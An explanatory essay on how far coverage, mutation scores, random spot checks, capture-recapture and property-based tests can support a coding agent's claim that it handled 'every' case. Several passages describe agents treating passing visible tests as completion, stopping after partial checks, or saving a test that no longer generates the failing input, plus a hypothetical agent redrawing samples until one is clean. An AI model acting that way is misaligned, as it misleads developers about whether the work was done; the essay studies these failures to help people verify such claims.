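This happens because every coverage criterion derives what must be covered from the program's text. When a programmer overlooks a case, inputs of that kind run code written for other cases, which the tests for those cases already cover. An empty list runs the same line as a list containing 4, so the coverage figure is the same whether or not the tests include an empty list. Coverage therefore can't reveal an overlooked case, whether that is an empty list or, as in the database task, a table whose key combines several columns.

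*Silent Success* (2026) describes the same gap in checking tools generally. The tools it surveys check a claim against the collection they are given, and none confirms that this is the collection the claim is about.

A stricter criterion can help if the code checks for the case. Shi and colleagues give the example of a Java function that begins with `if (obj == null || obj.isEmpty())`. One test with an empty string and another with a non-empty string cover both branches without testing null. MC/DC would require a test with null, because `obj == null` has to change the decision by itself. But if the programmer had written only `if (obj.isEmpty())`, no coverage criterion would require that test, and null would crash the function.

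To find a case the code doesn't mention, an agent has to look elsewhere, for example in the specification or real data, or try inputs that a program generates.

### Mutation testing

Coverage shows that a line ran, but not that a test would fail if the line were wrong. Mutation testing checks this with a tool that copies the program, introduces one small fault, such as replacing `/` with `*`, and runs the tests. The changed copy is a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

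If `/` is replaced with `*` in the one-line `average`, the test `average([4]) == 4` still passes, because four times one is also four. The mutant survives, so the test is weak even though its coverage is complete. The test `average([1, 2]) == 1.5` kills this mutant and every other one that replaces the division with another arithmetic operation.

Mutation testing can also lead an agent to boundary values. If a mutant of `late_fee` has `days >= 30` instead of `days > 30`, the two versions differ only at exactly 30 days, so only a test with that value can kill the mutant.

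But mutation testing only alters code that exists, so, like coverage, it can miss code that should have been written but wasn't. The improved test of `average` kills all those arithmetic mutants, yet the function still crashes on an empty list.

A perfect score may also be impossible, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. Inozemtseva and Holmes describe a loop that counts up from zero and stops when `index == 10`. Changing this to `index >= 10` has no effect, so no test can kill the mutant. Researchers exclude such equivalent mutants from the score, but no algorithm can identify all of them. An agent that finds surviving mutants has to judge whether each one survived because the tests are weak or because the change is harmless.

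There is good evidence that a test suite's ability to kill mutants is related to its ability to find real bugs. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, studied 357 real faults from five open-source programs. They found that mutant detection correlated with real fault detection, independently of coverage. Meta has since built ACH, a system in which a language model writes tests to kill mutants. According to *RM -RF* (2026), many of the ACH tests that Meta's engineers accepted substantially improved the mutation score without increasing line coverage.

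### Coverage and the bugs that tests find

Even if coverage can't establish that a program handles everything, it might still be a good sign that the tests find bugs. Inozemtseva and Holmes tested this on five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random subsets of the programs' own tests, 1,000 at each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on), and measured each subset's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

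Subsets with higher coverage killed more mutants, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among subsets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but shouldn't be a quality target.

Other researchers disagreed about whether to hold the number of tests constant. Gopinath and colleagues, at the same 2014 conference, compared 250 Java projects and found a strong correlation between coverage and killed mutants. Adding the number of tests did not improve their prediction. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) reviewed the conflicting studies in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* and argued against holding suite size constant. Developers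 often write one test per function or use case, so a suite normally grows as its coverage does, and random subsets of equal size are unrealistic.

Chen and colleagues make a reasonable case that the 2014 result understates how useful coverage is to a developer deciding which tests to add. But all these studies compare test suites with one another. Even a very strong correlation would mean only that suites with higher coverage tend to find more bugs, and a suite with full coverage could still miss some.

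Evidence on tests written by language models is more directly relevant to agents. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, collected 101,123 tests that 11 models had written for 318 Java methods with known bugs. They counted a bug as detected if at least one test passed on the corrected version of the method and failed on the buggy one.

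When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, the models with higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs. The correlation was 0.86, across only 13 data points (some models ran both with and without extended reasoning). Within a single model's output, the correlation was usually below 0.2. Coverage might therefore help a developer choose between models, but it would be much less useful for judging a single agent's report.

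When the models wrote tests from the buggy code, coverage in every comparison was only weakly related to bug detection. An agent that tests code it has just written is in a similar position, since that code may contain an unnoticed bug.

In one case, a Java method was supposed to compare the characters in two pieces of text, even if Java stored them as different types. The buggy version returned false whenever the types differed. A model that saw this version wrote a test asserting that "abc" stored as one type does not equal "abc" stored as another. The test passes and adds to coverage, but it will fail if somebody fixes the bug.

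To see which cases models leave out, Shi and colleagues had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods, and analysed the tests that ran successfully. The tests tried both true and false in more than 93% of the places where the researchers' rules called for them. They tried null in only 34.8% of the places that called for it, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%.

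The tests were even worse at checking error handling. Java programs put the code that deals with an error in a `catch` block. When the researchers emptied these blocks, the tests detected the change only about 10% of the time.

Planning seemed to help. GPT-5.4 tried null in 33% of the applicable places when it wrote its tests directly, and in 66% when it first wrote a plan listing inputs, branches and error conditions.

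These percentages are better evidence of which cases models tend to forget than of how often forgetting them leads to bugs. The rules call for null wherever Java's types allow it, even if the function's documentation forbids it. The study's program also couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments, so the tests may have tried more unusual values than it counted.

### When all the visible tests pass

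An agent often works in a project that already has tests, and it may treat a passing run as evidence that it has finished. This is risky if the task changes what the program should do, because the existing tests check for the old behaviour.

*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces DepBench, a benchmark built around this situation. In each of its 203 tasks, an agent has to upgrade a library that a project uses and repair the code that the upgrade breaks. The agent can run the project's existing tests, but the benchmark grades it with hidden tests from the developers' own upgrade. The researchers kept a task only if the hidden tests failed with the upgrade alone and passed with the developers' repair added. They also confirmed that the repair failed without the upgrade. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 104 tasks.

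Luo and colleagues then analysed 521 failed runs from four combinations of model and harness. In 322 of them (61.8%), the visible tests or the build had passed before the hidden tests failed. The share ranged from 38.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 78.8% for GPT-5.5, both running in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Two automated annotators reviewed the records, and the researchers counted a run only if both found that the visible tests or the build had passed.

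The 61.8% is a share of failures, so it isn't the probability that an agent with passing tests has failed. Calculating that probability would also require the number of successful runs in which the visible tests passed. Newer models may do better, although a stronger model could just be better at getting the visible tests to pass.

Many of the failures were incomplete repairs. In one task, a new version of a library for GitLab, a code-hosting service, changed its identifiers from ordinary integers to 64-bit integers. Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 updated part of the code to match, but left one function returning a list of ordinary integers. The code compiled well enough to run tests, but a hidden test failed because it required the new type.

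Another task involved a classic boundary value. The database project ArcadeDB was upgrading its library for Gremlin, a query language. The hidden test added one to the largest 64-bit integer and checked that the new version reported an overflow error. Several agents failed the task, although the library's upgrade guide describes this change and gives the same calculation as an example. The agents could therefore have taken this edge case from a written list of conditions.

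Agents ran tests far more often than they consulted such lists. Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 ran tests or builds in 186 of the 203 tasks but looked at documentation, release notes or other migration evidence in only 20. But reading this evidence wasn't enough by itself. Claude Code with Gemini 3.5 Flash consulted it in 110 tasks and completed only 53.

Agents that set up software show a similar pattern. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes results from DeployBench, which requires agents to install research software and checks whether it can run an experiment from the original paper. Of 181 failures, 102 occurred because the agent stopped after checks that didn't fully verify the task. In a separate study of installations, 90% of projects passed a static check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the researchers imported the packages.

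### What low coverage shows

Coverage is more useful for refuting a claim than for establishing one. If an agent reports that "everything was tested" and the coverage tool lists a line that never ran, that line is a counterexample. If an agent says it tested how an importer handles network errors, but the block that handles them never ran, the tests can't have checked that block, however many passed.

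This check usually takes one command, and the agent can restrict it to the lines it changed. Some of the untested lines may be impossible to run, such as a fallback for a status that the program never creates. The agent can name those lines and explain why they have no tests.

Once every line has run, the coverage report contains no more counterexamples, so the agent has to work from the requirements instead. It can check whether each condition in the specification or upgrade guide has a test. If the specification of `average` defines the result for an empty list, this check shows that the test is missing even though coverage is already 100%.

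## What a spot check can support

When a domain is too large to inspect in full, a reviewer can still inspect part of it. Suppose an agent reports that it has correctly updated all 400 files in a change. A developer has time to read 20, picks them at random and finds nothing wrong. The developer can then calculate how much this spot check supports the agent's claim.

### Twenty files out of 400

Suppose that six of the 400 files are in fact wrong. The developer misses all six if they are all among the 380 files left unread. The chance that the first one is there is 380 in 400. If it is, the chance for the second is 379 in 399, and so on:

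380/400 × 379/399 × 378/398 × 377/397 × 376/396 × 375/395 ≈ 0.73

So the developer sees nothing wrong about 73% of the time. The developer would have to read 157 files to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the six. If only one file were wrong, the chance of catching it would equal the share of files read, so a 95% chance would require reading 380.

In practice the developer doesn't know how many files are wrong, only that the sample was clean. The same formula gives the largest number of wrong files that would still leave a sample clean more than 5% of the time:

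| Files checked, none wrong | Wrong files the result can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 20 | up to 54 (13.5%) |
| 100 | up to 10 (2.5%) |
| 157 | up to 5 (1.25%) |
| 300 | up to 2 (0.5%) |
| 380 | 0 |

The first 100 checks rule out most of the bad possibilities, but lowering the limit from ten wrong files to none takes another 280 checks. Sampling is therefore a good way to put an upper limit on an error rate, but it gives poor support for the word "every". A developer who has read 380 files might as well read the last 20 and settle the claim.

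### The rule of three

For a very long list, or an endless supply of inputs, there is a simpler formula. If a share p of the items is wrong, one random check passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 100 checks without a failure, the bound on the error rate is about 3%, and after 300 it is about 1%.

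Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) presented this rule of three to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons remember it when they read about an operation with no recorded complications. The paper gives the formula for samples larger than 30, but it is still close for 20 checks, where it gives 15%, slightly above the exact 13.9%.

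One failure makes the claim about "every" false, and the rule of three no longer applies because it only covers checks that find no failures. With one failure in 100 checks, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7%.

The bounds are also awkward to combine, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a developer checks 100 random call sites in each of four equally large packages and finds no failures, so the bound for each package is 3%. Assuming the worst for all four would mean that up to 3% of all the call sites might be wrong, but the 400 clean checks together give an overall bound of 0.75%.

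*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects more broadly that a cautious upper bound can backfire when somebody uses it in a later decision, and recommends combining the new checks with what one already knows. For example, a developer who has found leftovers after most of an agent's earlier renames should be less reassured by 20 clean files than one who has never found any. That seems right, although the developer then has to defend the starting estimate as well as the sample. The rule of three needs no starting estimate, but its 95% describes how the method performs over many samples, not the chance that this agent's error rate is below the bound.

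### Why an agent's own choice of files doesn't count

Agents often write something like "I spot-checked 20 of the files and they were all correct". The rule of three doesn't apply to this claim, because the rule assumes that the agent picked the files at random.

An agent is likely to spot-check files that it remembers editing or that come first in a listing. If it overlooked a folder, the same oversight can leave errors there and keep the folder out of the spot check. If all six wrong files were in that folder, every file the agent checked elsewhere would pass, whether it checked 20 or 200.

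A short script can pick the files for a spot check at random from a list of every file the claim covers. It should run after the agent has finished, since an agent that knew the selection in advance could take more care over those files.

The rule also works only if the results are independent. If a generator produced 100 call sites from one template, they will probably all be right or all be wrong, so the developer learns little more from checking several than from checking one.

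If the checking agent notices only a share s of the errors in the items it checks, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). In the file-review experiments by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects whose evidence they had read in full. At that rate, 100 clean checks would give a bound of 3.6% instead of 3%. This calculation assumes that the agent misses errors at random. If it misunderstands what a correct time zone looks like, it may pass every wrong file it reads.

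Finally, the developer has to set the number of checks in advance. Suppose 20 of the 400 files are wrong. A random sample of 20 will be clean about 35% of the time. An agent that may keep drawing until a sample is clean, up to five times, and reports only the last sample will report a clean one about 88% of the time. If it also corrects the errors it finds along the way, a clean sample is even more likely, though most of the errors remain.

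Lawyers have run into the same problem in technology-assisted review, where software ranks documents by how relevant they seem to a case and reviewers work through them until they have found enough. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that a common stopping rule gives biased results. Under this rule, reviewers estimate recall (the share of relevant documents found) after each batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches their target. In a simple example with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, they would stop at an average recall of about 45%. The shortfall matters because courts have penalised parties for missing their stated targets.

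### Estimating what two searches missed

All these calculations assume that the list is complete. If an agent searched for call sites and checked a random sample of the results, the sample would show nothing about the sites the search missed.

To estimate how many animals live in an area, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If most of the second catch is already marked, there are probably few animals they haven't caught. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) explains how this capture-recapture method applies to defects found by several inspectors. The method applies to searches in the same way.

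Suppose one search finds 40 call sites and another finds 45, with 36 in common. The second search found 36 of the first one's 40, or 90%. If it did equally well on all call sites, its 45 are 90% of the total, so there are 50:

40 × 45 / 36 = 50

Together the searches found 40 + 45 − 36 = 49 different sites, so they probably missed about one. (The agent has to remove false matches first, because a false match on only one list raises the estimate.)

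The weak step is "if it did equally well on all call sites". Suppose the project has another 20 call sites that neither search can find because they build the function's name at runtime. The counts are still 40, 45 and 36, so the estimate is still 50, but the real total is 70. Together the searches found 49 call sites, which appears to be 98% of the total but is actually 70%.

The estimate is also too low if some sites are merely hard for both searches to find. For example, if each search has a 95% chance of finding each of 40 easy sites and a 20% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones, the two will together find about 47 of the 60 sites on average, and the estimate will be about 48. The estimate is too high if the searches specialise in different places. If one reads only Python code and the other only settings files, they may find few sites in common, which makes the estimate far too high,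 or none, which makes it impossible to calculate.

In practice, low estimates are the more common problem. Briand and colleagues tested estimation models on inspections of requirements documents by software professionals at NASA, where later work or the documents' history had revealed the defects. The typical estimate was too low for every model, and no model was accurate with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best models, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, had a typical error of 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also attributes underestimation to assumptions that software doesn't fully meet.

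Two AI reviewers can leave an even larger gap. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, found 56 in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so capture-recapture would put the total at about 102. Together the models had found 85, which suggests that 17 remained, when the real number was 65. Two reviews by Claude alone found only 64 between them, and the same formula would give a total below 80. (A program matched the models' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand, so the counts are approximate.)

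A second model therefore helped, but its search wasn't independent of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives one reason, which is that models often make the same mistakes. In a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. According to Song's summary of the results, they did so about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, so a stronger second model doesn't necessarily make the searches more independent.

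Adding more searches doesn't fix a blind spot they all share. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of results from people and language models that had screened research records for a review. Of the 316 records confirmed as eligible, seven were each found by only one workflow, which was human in every case. The study couldn't count eligible records that every workflow had missed, because it checked eligibility only for records that at least one workflow had selected.

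Capture-recapture is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two careful searches for the same thing find few of the same items, both are probably missing a lot. If they find almost all the same items, they may both be thorough, or they may both be unable to find items in the same places.

### Sampling what the search threw away

A more direct way to test a search is to check a random sample of the items it rejected. Lawyers call this an elusion test. It estimates elusion, the share of discarded or unreviewed documents that are relevant.

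Suppose a repository has 2,000 files and an agent's search finds hard-coded time offsets in 49 of them. A reviewer draws 300 of the other 1,951 files at random, reads them in full and finds no offsets. By the rule of three, at most about 1% of those 1,951 files contain one.

One percent of 1,951 files is about 19. If the search missed 19 files and found 49, its recall was only 72%. The reviewer has good evidence that nearly all the discarded files are clean, but much weaker evidence that the search found nearly all the offsets. This difference grows as offsets become rarer.

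*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators in legal document review of grossly exaggerating how precisely a sample can estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents. A sample that size is enough to estimate elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In a discarded pile of 500,000 documents, two percentage points is 10,000 documents.

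Even so, an elusion test has a big advantage over comparing two searches. A person who reads a whole file may notice `-18000`, or a line that subtracts five from the hour, even if no search pattern would match it. The test depends on the reader being able to recognise a missed item. The pile must also include files that the search tool skipped, such as hidden or generated ones, or the test will miss them too.

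### The chance that the next input shows something new

For a claim about edge cases, there may be no set of discarded inputs to sample. But a program can generate random inputs for as long as the developer likes, and it is then useful to estimate how likely the next input is to make the software do something it hasn't done before.

The statistician I. J. Good published an answer in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Count the kinds of behaviour that have occurred exactly once, and divide by the number of inputs:

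chance of something new ≈ (behaviours seen exactly once) / (inputs tried)

This works because any input in the sample can be treated as if it were the next one drawn. Its behaviour would be new only if no other input in the sample had produced it, so the share of inputs whose behaviour occurred only once is a reasonable estimate of how often a further input will produce something new. If 1,000 random dates make `parse_date` follow 30 different paths, and 12 of those paths occur only once, the estimate for the next date is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%.

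Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this estimate to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. In the main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the program had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was 447 / 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimated chance was about 0.8 in a million.

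No input had crashed the library. A crash would count as new behaviour, so the next input is at most as likely to cause a crash as it is to reveal something new. Böhme calls the chance of a crash the residual risk. It gives a developer a basis for deciding whether to stop or continue testing, which "no crashes after 24 hours" alone does not.

The estimate doesn't show that the fuzzer has tried everything. At eight in ten million, AFL could still find a new path about every 15 minutes on average. Böhme notes that the estimate covers only inputs AFL can produce from its starting files. If a generator never produces an empty list, the estimate contains no information about empty lists, however long the test runs.

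The number's meaning also depends on where the inputs come from. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to problems that users meet during a trial release. The result estimates the chance that another user will meet an unknown defect, which can't be estimated from a fuzzer's random inputs. Neither figure is much help in predicting whether an attacker will find a defect, because attackers look for rare inputs on purpose.

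The paper describes its estimate as an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In its simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 user encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true chance was 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of individual samples. A developer who wants 95% confidence needs to add a margin.

Later work found errors in both directions. Most modern fuzzers favour inputs similar to those that recently reached new code, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the test. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimates of residual risk are then much too low. A developer who relied on them might have to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

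The estimate can also be much too high if it counts lines or blocks of code instead of whole paths. One unusual input may run a thousand blocks for the first time, and each counts as something seen once. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026), this raises the count to 1,021 after 100 inputs, which gives an impossible "probability" of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that ran at least one block no other input had run. Only three of the 100 inputs did, which gives 3%. On real programs, their method's typical error was a fifth as large.

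Researchers are still working out when such estimates are reliable for fuzzers that adapt. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of estimating how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach, which existing methods tend to underestimate. It proposes testing whether the estimates become reliable once the number of program parts that have run exactly once equals the number that have run exactly twice.

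### Random, stratified and risk-directed checks

A developer with time to check 20 files also has to decide which ones to check. Suppose that in the change with 400 files, 40 contain old code that the agent may have misunderstood. The developer could draw all 20 at random from the 400. The developer could also take a stratified sample, which divides the files into groups and draws at random from each, here ten from the files with old code and ten from the rest. A risk-directed check would take all 20 from the files with old code.

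The table shows the chance of missing all six wrong files, depending on where they are. The figures for the risk-directed check apply when the developer picks at random within the old code.

| How the developer chooses 20 files | All six errors in the 40 old files | All six errors in the other 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73% | 73% |
| Stratified | 15% | 84% |
| Risk-directed | 1% | 100% |

The risk-directed check is by far the best way to find an error if the developer's suspicion is right, but it is useless if the suspicion is wrong. The random sample performs the same in both cases, so it can support a statement about the whole list. After 20 clean files, a reader can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 54 of the 400 are wrong.

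A stratified sample with no errors supports a separate statement about each group, but with only ten files from each, these statements are weak. About a quarter of either group could still be wrong. To estimate the error rate for the whole change, the developer must weight the results by group size. Otherwise the 40 old files would count as much as the other 360.

A risk-directed check that finds no errors supports a conclusion only about the files or group it covered. The developer may reasonably feel more confident about the rest because the hardest files were fine, but that confidence depends on a judgment about which files were hardest. Lewis and colleagues make a similar distinction in legal review, where reviewers may use any method to find relevant documents but need a random sample to certify how many they have found.

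With time for 60 checks, the developer could read all 40 old files and a random 20 of the other 360. If none were wrong, the developer would know that the claim was true of the old files. For the other 360, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that no more than 48 were wrong.

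## Property-based testing of claims about all inputs

A developer who spot-checks files has to read each file in the sample. When a claim is about inputs, a program can choose the sample inputs and check the results, if somebody can write a rule that every correct result obeys. Programmers call this property-based testing. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced it in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. Python programmers usually use the Hypothesis library.

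### A property, a generator and a counterexample

An ordinary test checks one input against one expected result, as in `average([1, 2]) == 1.5`. A property-based test checks a general rule, which Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write as a universal claim:

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here X is the set of possible inputs, f is the program, and P is the property, a rule that connects an input with its result. The precondition, pre, limits the claim to valid inputs. The test needs a generator, which draws inputs from X, and an oracle, which checks whether P holds for each result.

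Suppose an agent has rewritten the date functions in the billing package and reports that `parse_date` correctly reads every date that `format_date` writes. A developer can turn that claim into a test almost word for word:

```python
from datetime import date, datetime
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def format_date(d):
    return d.strftime("%d/%m/%y")

def parse_date(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%d/%m/%y").date()

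@given(st.dates(min_value=date(2000, 1, 1)))
def test_round_trip(d):
    assert parse_date(format_date(d)) == d
```

The line that starts with `@given` is the generator, which draws dates from 2000 onward. Hypothesis tries 100 of them by default. Python's dates run to the year 9999, so most of the draws are in the far future, and the test soon fails, perhaps on 19 August 7413.

That date doesn't make the cause of the failure clear, so Hypothesis shrinks it. It tries simpler dates and keeps a change only if the test still fails. It changes August to January and the 19th to the 1st, and lowers the year until any earlier year would pass the test. Hypothesis then reports 1 January 2069, which is enough to disprove the agent's claim. The simpler date makes the cause much easier to see. `format_date` writes the year as 69, and Python reads two-digit years from 69 to 99 as 1969 to 1999.

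Small counterexamples also help language models repair code. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave three models failing inputs of different lengths for the same bugs. The shortest inputs raised the share of easy competition problems solved by 13.2 percentage points, and the longest raised it by 9.1.

### What a passing run leaves open

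If the agent now writes years with four digits, the test passes. The test is written to cover every date from 2000 to 9999, but the run checked only 100 of them, so a pass shows only that the claim held for a sample. By the rule of three, 100 passes put an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, and that limit applies only to dates drawn the way this generator draws them.

More draws would lower the limit, but they don't help if the generator never produces the hard inputs. Suppose the agent had kept the two-digit years, decided that no invoice would be due after 2050, and added `max_value=date(2050, 12, 31)`. The test would then pass however long it ran. That cutoff may be reasonable for invoices, but the agent has to say that its claim now covers only dates up to 2050.

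Naziri and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent wrote tests for a function from PyTorch, a machine learning library. The agent found and reported that the function fails when given no dimensions to rearrange, but its final test no longer generates such calls. A developer who runs only the saved test sees it pass, and would have to read the agent's separate bug report to learn of the failure.

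A property can also be too weak. Suppose the specification puts the day first, but both date functions put the month first. Every date passes the round-trip test because the two mistakes cancel out, yet every invoice shows the wrong format. Similarly, a sorting test that checks only whether the output is in order will pass a function that drops elements or always returns an empty list. The test must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input.

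Preconditions can cause a subtler problem by discarding most of the larger inputs. Hypothesis has a function called `assume()` that discards any input that fails a condition. Suppose a function inserts a number into a sorted list, and its test generates random lists and discards the unsorted ones. A list with one element is always sorted, a list of two different numbers is sorted half the time, and a list of five different numbers is sorted only once in 120 times. The test may report 100 passes when nearly all of them came from very short lists. It is better to build valid inputs directly, in this case by sorting each random list.

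A test can miss bugs by discarding the inputs that would reveal them. In another test from the study by Naziri and colleagues, an agent generated queries for the PostgreSQL database and discarded any that the server rejected. The test found a real bug, but it could never detect a server wrongly rejecting a valid query.

### One bad value among four billion

Suppose a function takes a 32-bit integer and fails for exactly one value. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If a generator draws 10,000 of them uniformly at random, the chance that it hits the bad one is

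1 − (1 − 1/2³²)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.0000023

or about 2 in a million. An even chance would take about three billion draws, at which point the developer might prefer to try every value.

Good generators favor values that are likely to expose bugs. Hypothesis, for example, tries zero, very small values and the ends of the allowed range more often than uniform sampling would, because programs often fail there. With this bias, 100 draws may well find a bug that occurs only at the largest 32-bit integer, but the bias doesn't help find one that occurs only at 1,803,442,917.

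Coverage-guided generation can help with some of those values. A tool keeps the inputs that run new code and makes small changes to them. Suppose a program compares the four bytes of its input with a secret value one at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Random drawing needs about 4.3 billion tries on average to get all four right. A coverage-guided tool can keep an input once its first byte is right, then work on the next. If it changes one random byte to a random value each time, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of progress per try and needs about 4,096 tries on average to match all four. But if the program compares all four bytes in one step, coverage doesn't show partial matches and so can't guide the tool. Zest and FuzzChick combine coverage guidance with property-based testing.

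Both techniques find more bugs, but they make it harder to turn a clean run into a bound on the failure rate. Suppose a generator spends half its draws on a handful of boundary values. After 300 passes, only 150 draws have tested ordinary values, so the bound on their failure rate is 2%, not 1%. Coverage guidance makes each input depend on the earlier ones, so the rule of three no longer applies, and the usual estimates can be much too low, as Böhme and colleagues found for fuzzers. To estimate the failure rate in real use, a developer needs a separate run with inputs drawn the way users produce them.

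### What agents find when they write the tests

Most programmers who avoid property-based testing do so because good properties are hard to think of. Language models can suggest them, though early results were modest. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) had models write tests from the documentation of individual Python functions. With the best combination of model and prompt, about 42% of the tests ran without an error and passed. Some of the others were unsound, meaning they failed on results the documentation allowed.

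An agent can do better because it can run its tests and revise them. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 read Python code and its documentation, propose properties, test them and decide whether each failure was a real bug. The agent worked through 933 modules from 100 packages and wrote 984 bug reports, at a cost of $5.56 per report. The researchers reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They judged 28 (56%) to be valid, including 16 that they would have reported to the maintainers.

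One bug was in an Amazon cloud library's function for splitting a dictionary into chunks. The agent tested the property that joining the chunks should give back the original dictionary. Hypothesis shrank the failure to a dictionary with two entries and a chunk size of one, for which the function returned the first entry twice. The maintainers accepted a fix.

The properties the agent tested could also be wrong. For example, it tested whether a date library always put Easter on a Sunday and found years in which the library gave another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function could return dates in the older Julian calendar.

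Maaz and colleagues measured how many of the agent's bug reports were right, but couldn't measure how many bugs it missed. They also prompted the agent to leave out some valid inputs rather than include invalid ones, adding that "90% is good enough". This makes sense for a bug hunt, where false alarms waste people's time, but it means that the lack of a bug report doesn't show that a module works on all valid inputs.

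To measure how many bugs tests miss, researchers need programs with known bugs. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 problems, with 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. Each bug breaks a documented rule, but generic random inputs rarely trigger it. An agent gets credit for a bug if one of its tests fails on the library and passes once the researchers remove only that bug. The researchers tried both an open-ended prompt that asked for a failing test and a prompt that asked for Hypothesis tests of the documented rules.

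| Model | Bugs found, open-ended prompt | Bugs found, Hypothesis prompt | Problems with every bug found, Hypothesis prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 38.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | 21.0% |

(The table leaves out three models whose scores with the Hypothesis prompt fell between those of GLM and Grok.)

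Opus 4.8 did badly with the open-ended prompt because it usually stopped after one bug. It found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%. Asking for a failing test arguably encourages this, since a single test satisfies the request. Telling the model to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification roughly doubled its score, and teaching it which kinds of property to look for added almost nothing. A developer who wants evidence for a claim about "all" should therefore ask the agent to test every documented rule.

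Jing and colleagues also sampled failures that occurred with the Hypothesis prompt. In 31% of them, the agent had used `assume()` to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug. In another 31%, the generator's range was too narrow. A developer can check for both by reading a few lines of the test, without understanding the rest of the program.

These scores probably understate how well agents do on ordinary bugs, because the researchers dropped or redesigned any problem that two reference models solved completely. Newer models also do somewhat better. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark and found up to 88% of the bugs. Even at 88%, tests that the model treated as finished missed about one in eight bugs.

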